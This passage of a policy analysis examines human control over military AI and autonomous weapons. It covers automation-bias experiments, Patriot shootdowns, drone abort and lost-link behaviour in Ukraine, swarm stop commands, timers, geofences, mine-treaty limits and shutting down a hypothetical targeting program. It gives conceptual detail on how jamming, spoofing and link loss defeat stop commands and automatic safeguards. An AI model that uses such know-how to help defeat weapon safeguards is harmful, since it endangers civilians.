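The Army study attributed the shootdowns partly to automation bias, which is too much trust in a machine's output. Recent experiments suggest that the bias is real but depends heavily on who is making the decision and what they know.

The most direct military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a survey experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and background, they were less likely to follow bad advice from the algorithm and less likely to reject good advice. Defense One (2026) reports that the researchers wanted to test whether the pressures of battle make military people more likely to trust faulty outputs. A survey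 cannot reproduce those pressures, so the result is stronger evidence about education than about behaviour under fire.

Knowledge also mattered in a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short briefing on a new weapon could therefore make its operators more trusting, though the experiment did not test briefings.

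In a strike-approval experiment published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, particularly when the expected collateral damage was high. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias, the usual worry about such systems, but stress that this is a single study. The experiment also measured willingness to approve a strike, and people who are generally cautious about a machine may still miss an occasion when it is wrong.

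Other experiments found large effects. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations in which participants identified enemies and civilian allies and then heard an AI system's opinion, which was random. The advice reduced their accuracy by about 20% in both experiments. Participants were less willing to change their minds when they had identified someone as a civilian ally than as an enemy. This is somewhat reassuring about strikes on civilians, since it suggests that AI advice is less likely to persuade people to harm someone than to spare them.

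Radiologists are a useful comparison because they are experts who look for rare and dangerous things in ambiguous images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions affected very experienced radiologists less than inexperienced ones, but still made them much less accurate. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

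This is hard to reconcile with *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no reason to check carefully. Soldiers have good reason to check, but so did the Patriot crews, and the incentive didn't help them because they had nothing to check against.

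None of these experiments tested a weapon's crew on that weapon's controls. They also exposed people to far more mistakes than a mature weapon would. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. An operator whose system fails once in 1,000 missions may never have seen it fail, and could easily be more trusting than the radiologists were.

### Abort buttons, slower modes and consent

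The obvious remedy on a loitering munition is an abort feature such as the Switchblade's wave-off. An operator can use it in cases that no monitor would catch, such as when a bus pulls up beside the target. Its weakness is that the command must arrive in time, so a buyer needs to know how many seconds before impact the abort stops working.

Designers could show that number on the screen as a countdown, so that the operator does not waste time on an attack that can no longer be stopped. They could also make the munition continue its dive only while the operator holds down a button, so that an operator who is surprised or unsure stops the attack by letting go. But an enemy could then stop every attack by jamming the link. Designing the munition to continue when it loses contact would prevent this, but the operator could not stop an attack while the link was down.

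Requiring consent before each attack works on the same principle. Hawley explains that Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only after an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.

But consent is a weak safeguard when the information behind it is wrong. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire based on a false symbol and an unanswered query. With targeting software, the problem can begin earlier. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that in ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the machine's choice. If the software has already removed the other targets, the commander never sees them and so cannot correct its choice.

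Slower modes also tend to fall out of use. Hawley recalls that when the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using automatic mode at all. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit. The Army then used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The mode's apparent success made the Army complacent, and the exception became normal practice. Hawley also criticises the mode for giving operators few points at which they can influence an engagement without taking over completely. More such points would let a crew slow down one doubtful decision while the system dealt with the rest.

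### What training can and cannot fix

The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, supported by changes in software, displays and training. Hawley quotes another recommendation from the board's work, that training should include confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". These scenarios are meant to give operators experience of the machine being wrong, which they rarely get in normal service.

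Simple warnings may help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment on classifying tissue samples, found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. The West Point results also fit the idea that education improves judgement about when to trust software.

After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had not lengthened training substantially, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred during tests of software upgrades, especially when the test departed from its script. More simulator time would help only partly, because the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are the hardest to simulate.

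Even when officers are trained to override AI, incentives can discourage them from doing so. The Modern War Institute at West Point has published the argument that a commander who follows personal judgement and is wrong may look negligent, while one who follows an AI recommendation can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. An army that wants its officers to override machines would have to protect those who do so for good reasons but are wrong.

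### When waiting costs lives

Armed forces have a serious objection to involving a person in every decision. If dozens of missiles arrive together, operators who must approve each interception will be overwhelmed, and the missiles they do not reach will kill people. Despite his criticism of Patriot, Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation. He adds that even a single ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to control the details of the engagement, and that operators can trust automation too little as well as too much.

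The 2003 record supports him on this point. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and that none of them caused damage or loss of life. The automation contributed to three deaths, but it probably also prevented others. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot crews to get its permission for every launch, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so his view was not tested.

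The ICRC replies that speed is partly a choice. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina argues that autonomous systems may need to be "designed and used at human speed" so that people can still intervene. She shares the ICRC's view that decisions made before an attack cannot replace control during it.

This is convincing for weapons like Thistle. The attacker chooses when to begin, and can usually fly slower, launch fewer drones or wait for a clearer picture. Delay is risky because a rocket launcher may fire while the operator hesitates, but the attacker still controls some of the timing. In missile defence, the enemy controls all of it. The defender's design choices cannot slow an incoming ballistic missile, so requiring real-time human judgement about each one would in practice mean letting some of them through.

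In those few cases, people have to exercise most of their judgement earlier, despite Defina's objection. The British inquiry thought the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. Either measure might have saved the Tornado without requiring the missile crew to decide faster.

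But the need for automation in one task does not justify it in every other task the same battery performs. The Patriot battery that killed the Tornado's crew was responding to one supposed missile, not a mass attack, and had about a minute to decide. That is enough time for a human to decide if the battery's operators can independently check what their screen shows.

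## Lost communications and automatic limits

The Patriot crews of 2003 had working controls but saw no reason to use them. A drone operator, by contrast, may see a mistake on the screen and press the abort button in time, but if the link is down, the command won't reach the drone. What the drone does next depends on how engineers programmed it to behave without a link and on its onboard limits.

### Why a stop command may not arrive

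A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies on which a drone receives signals. The Christian Science Monitor described in 2024 how such transmitters create a protective dome around themselves, where pilots lose control of their drones. Radio power falls with the square of distance. If a drone is 20 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from an equally powerful jammer beside the target, the jammer's signal arrives 400 times stronger than the operator's. The link is therefore weakest near the target, where the operator is most likely to see a reason to abort.

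A jammer beside the target overwhelms the drone's receiver, but the operator's receiver is 20 kilometres away. If the video uses a different frequency from the commands, the operator may still clearly see a child walking up to the target while no command reaches the drone.

Distance and terrain can cut the link without any enemy action. Over flat ground, the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly

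4.12 × (√height of the drone + √height of the operator's antenna),

with both heights in metres. An operator with a 2-metre antenna can reach a drone at 100 metres from about 47 kilometres away, but a drone at 5 metres from only about 15. A drone attacking a truck 30 kilometres away would lose contact in roughly the last 34 metres of its descent. Hills and buildings shorten the range further.

Satellite links are not limited by the horizon, but they can still drop or be cut off. The Hornet, a loitering munition that Ukraine uses, communicates through a Starlink terminal. Steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes break the connection because the antenna loses the satellite, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a Business Insider report of August 2026. The company that runs the satellites can also cut the service.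 Moroziuk (2026) reports in *'Very difficult to defeat'* that in early February 2026 SpaceX blocked unauthorised Starlink terminals used by Russian forces.

Russia replaced Starlink with mesh radios, which let each drone relay signals to others. Moroziuk describes footage, released by Russian forces on 29 September, of a strike on a business centre in Kyiv. A Ukrainian presidential adviser, Serhii Beskrestnov, said that one drone hit the building while a second circled at nearly 3 kilometres, relaying the signal and filming. The link survived even though Ukraine had jammers throughout the city. Such a network could also carry a stop command, but a good link does not ensure that an operator will send one, and in this strike it helped the operator steer the drone into the building.

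Armed forces also switch radios off on purpose, because an enemy can locate a transmitter and fire at it. A drone that never transmits can still receive a stop command, but an operator who gets no video has little idea when to send one.

An enemy may also try to send stop commands of its own. Digital signatures offer good protection against this, though not against jamming. The operator signs each command with a secret key, and the drone carries only the key that checks signatures, so an enemy who captures a drone cannot use it to forge commands. Each command also needs a time stamp or serial number, or the enemy could record a genuine stop command and replay it later.

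### What a drone can do without a link

Engineers choose the lost-link behaviour before launch. They also have to choose how long an interruption must last before the link counts as lost, because radio signals often drop out briefly. If the software waits five seconds, a drone diving at 100 kilometres an hour travels 139 metres before it reacts.

The table compares six behaviours for an armed drone with the Department of Defense directive and the ICRC's position on autonomous weapons.

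| Behaviour | Main costs | US directive | ICRC position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch point | Needs navigation that the enemy may also be jamming; can lead the enemy to the crew | Complies | Also needs a way to become harmless |
| Loiter until the link returns | Drains the battery, exposes the drone to fire and only postpones the choice | Complies until the time limit | Also needs a way to become harmless |
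| Land | Leaves a warhead on the ground for anyone to find | Complies | Complies if landing disarms the warhead for good |
| Abort and climb away | Loses the target and leaves the drone armed | Complies | Also needs a way to become harmless |
| Self-destruct | Loses the drone; the blast may hurt people below | Complies | Meets the fallback requirement |
| Continue the attack | Nobody can call it off | Complies within the intended time and area | Outside the paper's scope if a person chose the target; otherwise needs self-destruction or self-neutralisation |

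Almost everything complies with the directive because the 2023 text dropped its one explicit rule on lost communications. An autonomous weapon may keep operating without a link within the intended time and area. The governability principle adds little, since a drone designed to continue without a link is behaving as intended when it does so.

The ICRC column uses a strict reading of the ICRC's fallback requirement, which is self-destruction or self-neutralisation. Under this reading, flying home does not qualify, because a drone that runs out of battery on the way comes down with a live warhead. But the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes those that merely "lock on" to a pre-defined target. Its demands for deactivation and self-neutralisation therefore do not cover the lost-link behaviour that matters most in Ukraine, although operators must still cancel an unlawful attack as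 far as feasible.

Forces choose to continue because the other five options let a jammer defeat the attack. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20% under manual control and 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation. To hit ten targets, a unit would need 50 to 100 drones under manual control and about 13 or 14 with autonomous navigation. Part of the gain comes from making up for unskilled pilots rather than from resisting jamming, and CSIS notes that the strikes are not very precise. Even so, a commander with few drones would find it hard to give up that gain to keep the ability to abort a strike.

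Continuing the attack after the link is lost can also be safer for people nearby. A manually flown drone that loses its link close to the target may crash into whatever lies ahead, whereas one locked onto a target heads for something a person chose. The sensible behaviour probably changes during the flight. Before the operator has marked a target, the drone could loiter for a minute and then return home. Once a target is marked, it could finish the attack, provided that its warhead disarms if it misses.

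### How target lock spread in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces call the feature "target lock". The operator marks a target on the video feed, and the software then compares each new camera image with the marked one and corrects the drone's course. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explained in June 2025 that the drone can follow a moving target. The software keeps steering the drone if jamming cuts its link to the operator.

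The institute's report found that neither side was fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. A later news report, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, said Ukraine had since introduced dozens of such systems and put some of them in thousands of drones. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

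The defence publication Janes (2026) gives the largest recent figure, citing a defence source who said Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months. Most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting, according to the source, and the munition can fly more than 200 kilometres. This account comes from one unnamed person, who may want the weapon to look successful.

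Smaller drones are far more numerous. *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026) quotes the manufacturer Yaroslav Azhnyuk as saying that Ukraine will produce over 7 million first-person-view (FPV) drones this year. A pilot steers these small aircraft through a camera. It is unclear how many have target lock. Dozens of units use Azhnyuk's own model, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, and NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that the drone's onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres.

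A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the link fails at the start of that stretch, the operator's last look at the target is 18 seconds old when the drone hits. A family can come out of a doorway in that time, but the military situation rarely changes completely. The risk grows with distance. A drone that loses contact 20 kilometres out flies for 12 minutes with nobody watching, and one that covers 200 kilometres alone flies for two hours. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who warns that a system error on a flight that long could make the drone a danger to civilians or friendly forces.

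### Whether an operator can still call the attack off

While the link works, an operator can abort after lock-on if the manufacturer has provided for it. The best public evidence that a locked drone can break off late is a test near Kyiv in December 2024. Mint's *How Ukraine uses cheap AI-guided drones to deadly effect against Russia* describes the drone locking onto a white Lada from 100 metres up, diving, and breaking off 2 metres from the car. The test does not show that an operator could do this under Russian jamming. Reports on lock-on mostly cover hits and give little idea of how often operators abort a locked attack or how often the attempt fails.

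If a drone relies on a communications link, its operator cannot stop it once the link is lost, though automatic safeguards such as a timer may remain.

Ukraine says that people, not AI, must decide on every strike, and that the human decision has already been made. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that all the systems now on the battlefield keep a human in the loop "to a significant extent", as UNIAN rendered it in Ukrainian. This seems fair for a drone that follows one marked truck for 18 seconds. But smoke may hide the truck, and there may be two similar trucks on the road when the smoke clears. The software then has to find the target again, and if it matches the wrong truck, it has in effect selected a new target that no person chose.

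Some systems already go further. According to UNIAN, Ukraine claims that when some drones lost their signal during Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, AI kept them on a planned route and their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. A military airfield is a comparatively safe place for this because it has few civilians and bombers are easy to recognise. An expert interviewed by UNN describes a less restricted system, in which an operator guides the drone to an area and it searches for its target alone after losing contact. Under the US definitions, such a drone is an autonomous weapon even if a person flew it most of the way.

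CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes, partly from Ukrainian analysis of captured V2U drones, that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat and kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Digi24's *Dronele care vânează soldați*, citing a BBC report, says Beskrestnov examined another captured drone that neither sent nor received signals. In July 2026 he described a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, that carried only a camera and a computer and had no control antenna. Litnarovych (2026), in *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*, says only that such a drone "may be able" to complete its mission alone.

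A drone with no receiver has no communications link, so the question of lost-link behaviour does not arise. No operator can abort its attack, however early a mistake becomes visible.

### When only part of a swarm stops

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with each other, for example by dividing up targets. Stopping a swarm is harder than stopping the same number of separate drones.

Suppose an operator sends a stop command to 20 drones and each has a 90% chance of receiving it. On average two will miss it, and the chance that all 20 receive it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Sending the command three times would raise each drone's chance to 99.9% and the chance of reaching all of them to 98%, but only if every attempt were independent, and a drone behind a hill will probably miss all three.

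The remaining drones may also take over the targets of those that stopped. Suppose the 20 drones are assigned ten targets, two drones to each, and eight receive the command and leave. If the software treats those eight as if they had been shot down, the other 12 redistribute the targets and still attack all ten.

The drones could relay the stop command to each other over a mesh network, which would reach the one behind the hill. A forged command would spread the same way, so every drone has to check the signature itself. Each drone would also need to signal to the others that it has been stopped, rather than just go silent, and the operator would want confirmation from each of them. Under jamming, that confirmation may not arrive even when the stop command did.

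Engineers can avoid the need for a stop command by giving the swarm permission that expires. Each drone may begin an attack only if it has received a signal in, say, the last 30 seconds, and the operator stops the swarm by ceasing to send the signal. This works even on a drone that has lost contact. But an enemy can then halt the whole swarm by jamming the signal, so the designer faces the same choice as with a single drone. Expiring permission also does not stop a drone that has already begun its final dive, unless it needs current permission to continue the dive.

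These examples assume that someone can predict what the group will do. The ICRC doubts that this is always possible, and lists certain swarm technologies among the weapons likely to have unpredictable effects, a category it wants states to ban. A small group with fixed rules for sharing targets might fall outside that ban, but its operator would still have to assess what would happen if only some members received the order to stop.

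### Limits that work without a link

A timer, the simplest automatic limit, starts at launch and ends the mission after a set period. Jammers cannot affect it because the clock is inside the drone. But a timer limits distance only loosely. If Thistle, the imaginary drone with a 90-minute limit, flew at 100 kilometres an hour and its navigation failed, it could end up anywhere within 150 kilometres of its launcher. A badly designed timer might also restart from zero after a brief power failure. Someone still has to choose the safe state that the drone enters when the time runs out.

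A geofence is a geographic boundary stored in the drone's memory. The software compares the drone's position with this boundary and blocks attacks outside it. The geofence is only as accurate as the position estimate, which usually comes from satellite navigation signals that are weak by the time they reach the ground.

Jamming and spoofing weaken a boundary in different ways. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, the drone has to estimate its position from its own motion sensors, and small errors add up. Assuming the error grows by 1 metre per second, the estimate would be 1.8 kilometres off after half an hour. To be sure of staying inside its ten-by-ten-kilometre box, Thistle would then have to keep 1.8 kilometres away from every edge, which leaves only 41% of the box to search. Drone makers who won't accept that loss will be tempted to let the drone search until its estimated position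 reaches the edge.

Spoofing is more dangerous because the drone has no sign that anything is wrong. If a false signal places Thistle 3 kilometres west of where it is, Thistle can fly 3 kilometres past the eastern boundary while its software calculates that it is still inside. The ICRC cites spoofing, hacking and unforeseen interactions with other weapons as reasons why autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

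Camera navigation could partly solve this problem. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that compare roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite pictures, because the enemy often degrades or spoofs GPS. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a similar system that lets a drone continue its mission with every radio and satellite-navigation link jammed. Russia's Geran drones now do something similar with Google map imagery, according to Murdoch (2026) in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. Both armies want this technology to reach their targets, but software could use the same position estimate to enforce a boundary under jamming. Fog, snow or a featureless plain can still leave the software with nothing to match,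 so a careful designer would forbid attacks whenever the match is poor.

A target list restricts a weapon to certain types of object, such as rocket launchers. It needs no outside signal, but it depends on the recognition software whose mistakes it is supposed to contain. The list stops Thistle from attacking a bus only if the software does not mistake the bus for a launcher. This problem is worse for lists of people. A Ukrainian company, DevDroid, makes machine guns that detect and track people automatically, but it has not enabled automatic firing. A DevDroid employee told the BBC, according to Digi24, that AI might not be able to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one in the same uniform.

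The ICRC also wants limits on how many engagements an autonomous weapon can carry out. This is probably the hardest limit to defeat, because an army can enforce it by loading less ammunition. A loitering munition can explode only once, so the useful limit for these weapons is on how many an operator launches together.

A flight-termination device ends the flight by cutting the engine, forcing a dive or setting off a small charge. Rocket ranges use such devices to stop a rocket that strays towards a populated area. Some act on a radio command, others when their own sensors show that the vehicle has left its permitted path. An automatic version could serve as a last resort on a drone, ideally with its own power supply and sensors so that it still works if the main computer crashes. But the device adds weight and cost to a machine that may be cheap and disposable, and it cannot direct the wreckage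 to a safe place.

Self-neutralisation is meant to make the warhead safe after the flight. A fuze can go dead when its battery runs out, and it could also lock itself after the drone hits the ground without exploding. A clearance team still has to treat the munition as live, because a neutralised warhead may look the same as a defective one.

Combining limits helps only if they can fail separately. If a timer and a boundary each fail once in 100 flights, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight once in 10,000. If both run on the same computer, they both stop working when it freezes.

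The ICRC holds that a self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor-based fuze does not replace a commander's judgement, and does not by itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. If a commander knows that refugees will reach the search area within the hour, a working 90-minute timer does not justify launching.

### What the mine treaties require

States have already set numerical limits for weapons that nobody can call back after release. The 1907 Hague convention on sea mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them loses control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss.

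The one-hour limit restricts how far a mine can drift while it is still dangerous. In a current of 2 knots, a mine would drift about 3.7 kilometres before it had to be harmless. The hour starts when control is lost, which makes the convention the closest old equivalent to a modern lost-link rule.

The 1907 Hague Convention VIII applies only if every belligerent in a war is a party. States with older mines undertook to convert them "as soon as possible", but the convention set no deadline. According to the abstract of a legal history, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never been strictly applicable in any war since 1907, though it has influenced customary law.

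The rules for land mines are more exact. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, covers anti-personnel mines delivered by artillery, rockets or aircraft. Manufacturers must design and build them so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines still functions as a mine 120 days after delivery.

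The treaty requires two mechanisms to get from the first figure to the second. If the self-destruct charge leaves 10% of the mines intact, the most the treaty allows, the backup has to disable 99 out of every 100 of those. The Protocol defines this backup, self-deactivation, as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component such as a battery. This is a good choice because a battery runs down without any sensor, software or signal.

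Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same figures unless the force keeps them in a marked, fenced and monitored area. A less reliable mine is therefore allowed where soldiers are there to keep civilians out. Limits on autonomous weapons could follow the same approach, with looser ones for a supervised gun in a closed area and stricter ones for a drone sent out unsupervised.

For anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance, the Protocol requires, "to the extent feasible", an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup, so that the mine stops functioning as a mine when it no longer serves its military purpose. It sets no percentage, unlike the rule on anti-personnel mines. The ICRC's 2025 proposal for autonomous weapons that users cannot stop follows this wording almost exactly. It is stricter in dropping the feasibility exception for the mechanism itself,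 but it also sets no percentage. Under this wording, a military could argue that a drone serves its purpose for as long as there might be an enemy launcher below.

Parties to the amended Protocol II could declare that they would delay applying its self-destruction and self-deactivation figures to existing mines for up to nine years after it entered into force. The United Nations' status page, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, records 106 parties and entry into force on 3 December 1998, so the delay could last until December 2007. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists such a declaration by Belarus in 2004.

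Both percentages are standards for design and construction, and a factory test may not predict how a mine performs after years in a depot or a winter in mud. The Protocol requires parties to report annually on the steps they take to meet the technical requirements, but not to count failures in the field. The reports therefore cannot show whether mines in use perform as well as the treaty requires.

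### Whether AI weapons could have a number

A numerical standard for AI weapons could combine the two treaties. Following the Hague rule, it would require autonomous munitions to become unable to attack within a fixed time after their users lose control. It would also cap the share that may remain dangerous after that time, as the Protocol does.

The time limits for mines would not suit drones. A 30-day limit would have no effect on a munition that flies for 45 minutes. The Hague limit of one hour is closer to drone flight times, but some designs could exceed it. If Thistle loses radio contact as it enters its box 20 minutes after launch, it can search for another 70 minutes before its timer ends the mission, ten minutes longer than a one-hour rule would allow. A treaty could set different times for different weapons, but a limit that always matched the weapon's endurance would not restrict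 its use.

The number of weapons also matters. If an army launched 7 million drones and 1 in 1,000 stayed dangerous, 7,000 live warheads would be left behind. Most FPV drones today are not autonomous weapons, and many explode on their targets, so the real number under such a rule would be lower. But a failure rate that seemed strict for mines could still leave a serious danger if armies start to use autonomous munitions in the same numbers. Negotiators could also limit quantity, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions offers a precedent. The ICRC points out that the convention uses a numerical limit, exempting a munition from its ban only if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to engage a single target object and equipped to destroy and deactivate itself.

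A numerical standard works best for the fuze, the part of the weapon that behaves like a mine, because a manufacturer can test thousands of identical fuzes and count how many are still live after an hour. The rate at which Thistle mistakes a lorry for a launcher changes with the season, the enemy's camouflage and each software update, so a figure measured on a test range in July may be wrong in Ukraine in January. A treaty could require weapons to become harmless at a stated rate, but it could not guarantee in the same way that they attack the right targets before then.

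Outsiders could check some of these rules from wreckage. Beskrestnov saw from a crashed Molniya that it had no control antenna, and an inspector could similarly find out whether a fuze has a second battery. Software limits are harder to check. Nobody can tell from a burnt circuit board whether the drone would have stopped searching after 60 minutes, and a government could change that setting the day after an inspection. A treaty should therefore probably apply its numerical limit to a physical part, such as the fuze's power supply, and treat software timers and boundaries as additional safeguards.

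## Switching off AI software and who holds the switch

A program that recommends targets is harder to switch off than a loitering munition, which is in one place and can do no more harm once its fuze is dead. The program may run on a central server and on laptops in six headquarters, some of which rarely connect to the network, so shutting down the server leaves the laptops running. Developers could make every copy renew its permission to run each day, but a headquarters that lost its connection would then lose the program too. Even after the last copy stops, its past recommendations remain in databases and orders, and officers keep acting on them.

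### One wrong target, from model to strike list

Suppose a headquarters uses a program called Sorrel to search satellite pictures for ammunition stores. An update on Monday morning makes Sorrel mistake some farm buildings for ammunition stores when lorries are parked outside. That afternoon it recommends a dairy, with a score of 94%.

An analyst looks at the picture, sees the lorries and accepts the recommendation. The dairy enters the target database under the analyst's name, so the entry looks like a person's finding. On Tuesday a planner chooses a bomb and estimates civilian casualties as if the dairy were a depot with a few guards, but a family sleeps above the milking shed. On Wednesday the commander approves a strike list that includes the dairy, and the staff send it to an air base and an allied headquarters. Meanwhile, a second program, which looks for supply routes, treats the dairy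 as a depot and recommends bombing a bridge on the road to it.

On Thursday morning an officer notices the pattern of farm buildings, and an administrator switches off every copy of Sorrel within a minute. The deactivation succeeds completely, but an aircraft will still bomb the dairy that night unless someone takes further action.

| Where the error is now | What someone has to do | Why it is easy to miss |
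|---|---|---|
| Target database | Withdraw the entry | It carries the analyst's name |
| Casualty estimate | Discard it, along with any plan that uses it | A number does not show what it assumed |
| Strike list | Remove the target and tell everyone who received the list | Old copies still look valid |
| Allied headquarters | Ask the ally to remove the target and confirm | The ally may have copied it into its own system |
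| Air base | Cancel the mission or recall the aircraft | The crew may already have taken off |
| Recommendation to bomb the bridge | Withdraw it | It came from a program that has no fault |
| Sorrel's training data | Delete the analyst's acceptance | It would teach the next version that the dairy is a depot |

The dairy is probably not the only mistake. Suppose Sorrel recommended 400 targets a day for three days, and analysts accepted 300 of the 1,200. Rechecking those 300 at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, or 20 hours for five analysts working without a break. Any strike planned for those 20 hours may therefore happen before its target is rechecked, unless the commander suspends it.

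To decide which targets to recheck first, administrators can run the previous version of Sorrel on the same pictures and list the accepted targets that it would not have recommended. If there are 40, the five analysts can recheck them in under three hours. The other 260 still need a check, because the two versions may share some errors, but the dairy will probably be rechecked early.

This works only if each entry records which program and version proposed the target. Without that record, the staff would have to suspect every target added since Monday, including the ones analysts found themselves.

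The duty to cancel an unlawful attack does not settle when the commander must act, because on Thursday morning the staff know that the program that proposed the dairy was faulty, but nobody yet knows that the dairy is not a military target. The planners who suspended the strikes on a Yugoslav convoy in 1999 had a similar doubt, and the sensible course here is also to suspend the strikes until someone has rechecked the targets.

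### Working without the program

Rolling back to an earlier version is usually the easiest fallback, but it fails if the update did not introduce the fault. If the enemy has learned to disguise an ammunition store as a farm, last week's version will make the same mistakes. The supplier may also have retired the old version, or that version may no longer be able to read the current database.

A second option is to switch to another supplier's model. NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memorandum, gives agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they can quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors. The White House presents this partly as a remedy for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". However, two models trained on similar pictures may make the same mistake, such as identifying a dairy as a depot.

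The last resort is to do the work by hand. If an analyst can find and document eight targets a day without Sorrel, five analysts produce 40, compared with the 100 a day they were accepting from the program. That is manageable if the commander accepts fewer strikes. If the commander insists on the old pace, the analysts will have to check each target less carefully, just after learning that checks matter. Some of them may have joined after Sorrel arrived and never done the work by hand, and the Patriot crews of 2003 showed how skills fade when a machine takes over a task.

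Switching off the whole program may also remove a safeguard. If Sorrel checks every proposed target against a list of hospitals and schools, switching it off also ends that check for targets that people chose. Administrators should be able to switch off the search for targets and keep the check.

### What US guidance asks of developers

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, published guidelines in November 2021 for applying the Pentagon's AI principles. They consist of worksheets for companies and officials to complete during planning, development and deployment. The unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes how 11 companies tried them out.

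The guidelines are recommendations, although a contract can oblige a company to follow them. The unit wanted companies to admit weaknesses without fear of legal trouble, so it counts the process as successful if the team has identified and documented problems, even if it has not solved them. In principle, Sorrel's maker could properly complete the process while recording that the program has no tested way to return to an earlier version. Some companies at first gave answers too short to show whether their program complied.

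The review's worst findings concern what happens after delivery. The department often lacked the people or tools to monitor a supplier's AI, so it depended on the supplier to monitor itself, and the military customer rarely set aside money for monitoring. As far as the Defense Innovation Unit knew, nobody in the defence establishment had yet audited an AI system in service. Most suppliers that reached the deployment stage were also slow or reluctant to share how they maintained and updated their models unless the government specifically required it. Officials who don't know when a model changed will find it hard to identify which version to restore. These findings are four years old, but the GAO's 2026 survey suggests the problem remains.

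The department's Responsible AI Toolkit builds on these worksheets, according to the Department of Defense's slides *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*. Its question about stopping is in the department's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*: "Is there a process for system rollback and/or stoppage?" The question is worth asking before development, but "and/or" lets a team answer yes if it can do only one of the two. For Sorrel, a yes might mean that an administrator can shut down the main server. A reviewer would still not know how long that takes, whether the shutdown reaches the laptops, or what happens to targets that analysts have already accepted.

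The same list has other questions that would help, including how the team will detect errors and whether feedback later used to update the model might have the same problems as the original data. If the team returned to the second question after each update, it would catch the analyst's acceptance of the dairy.

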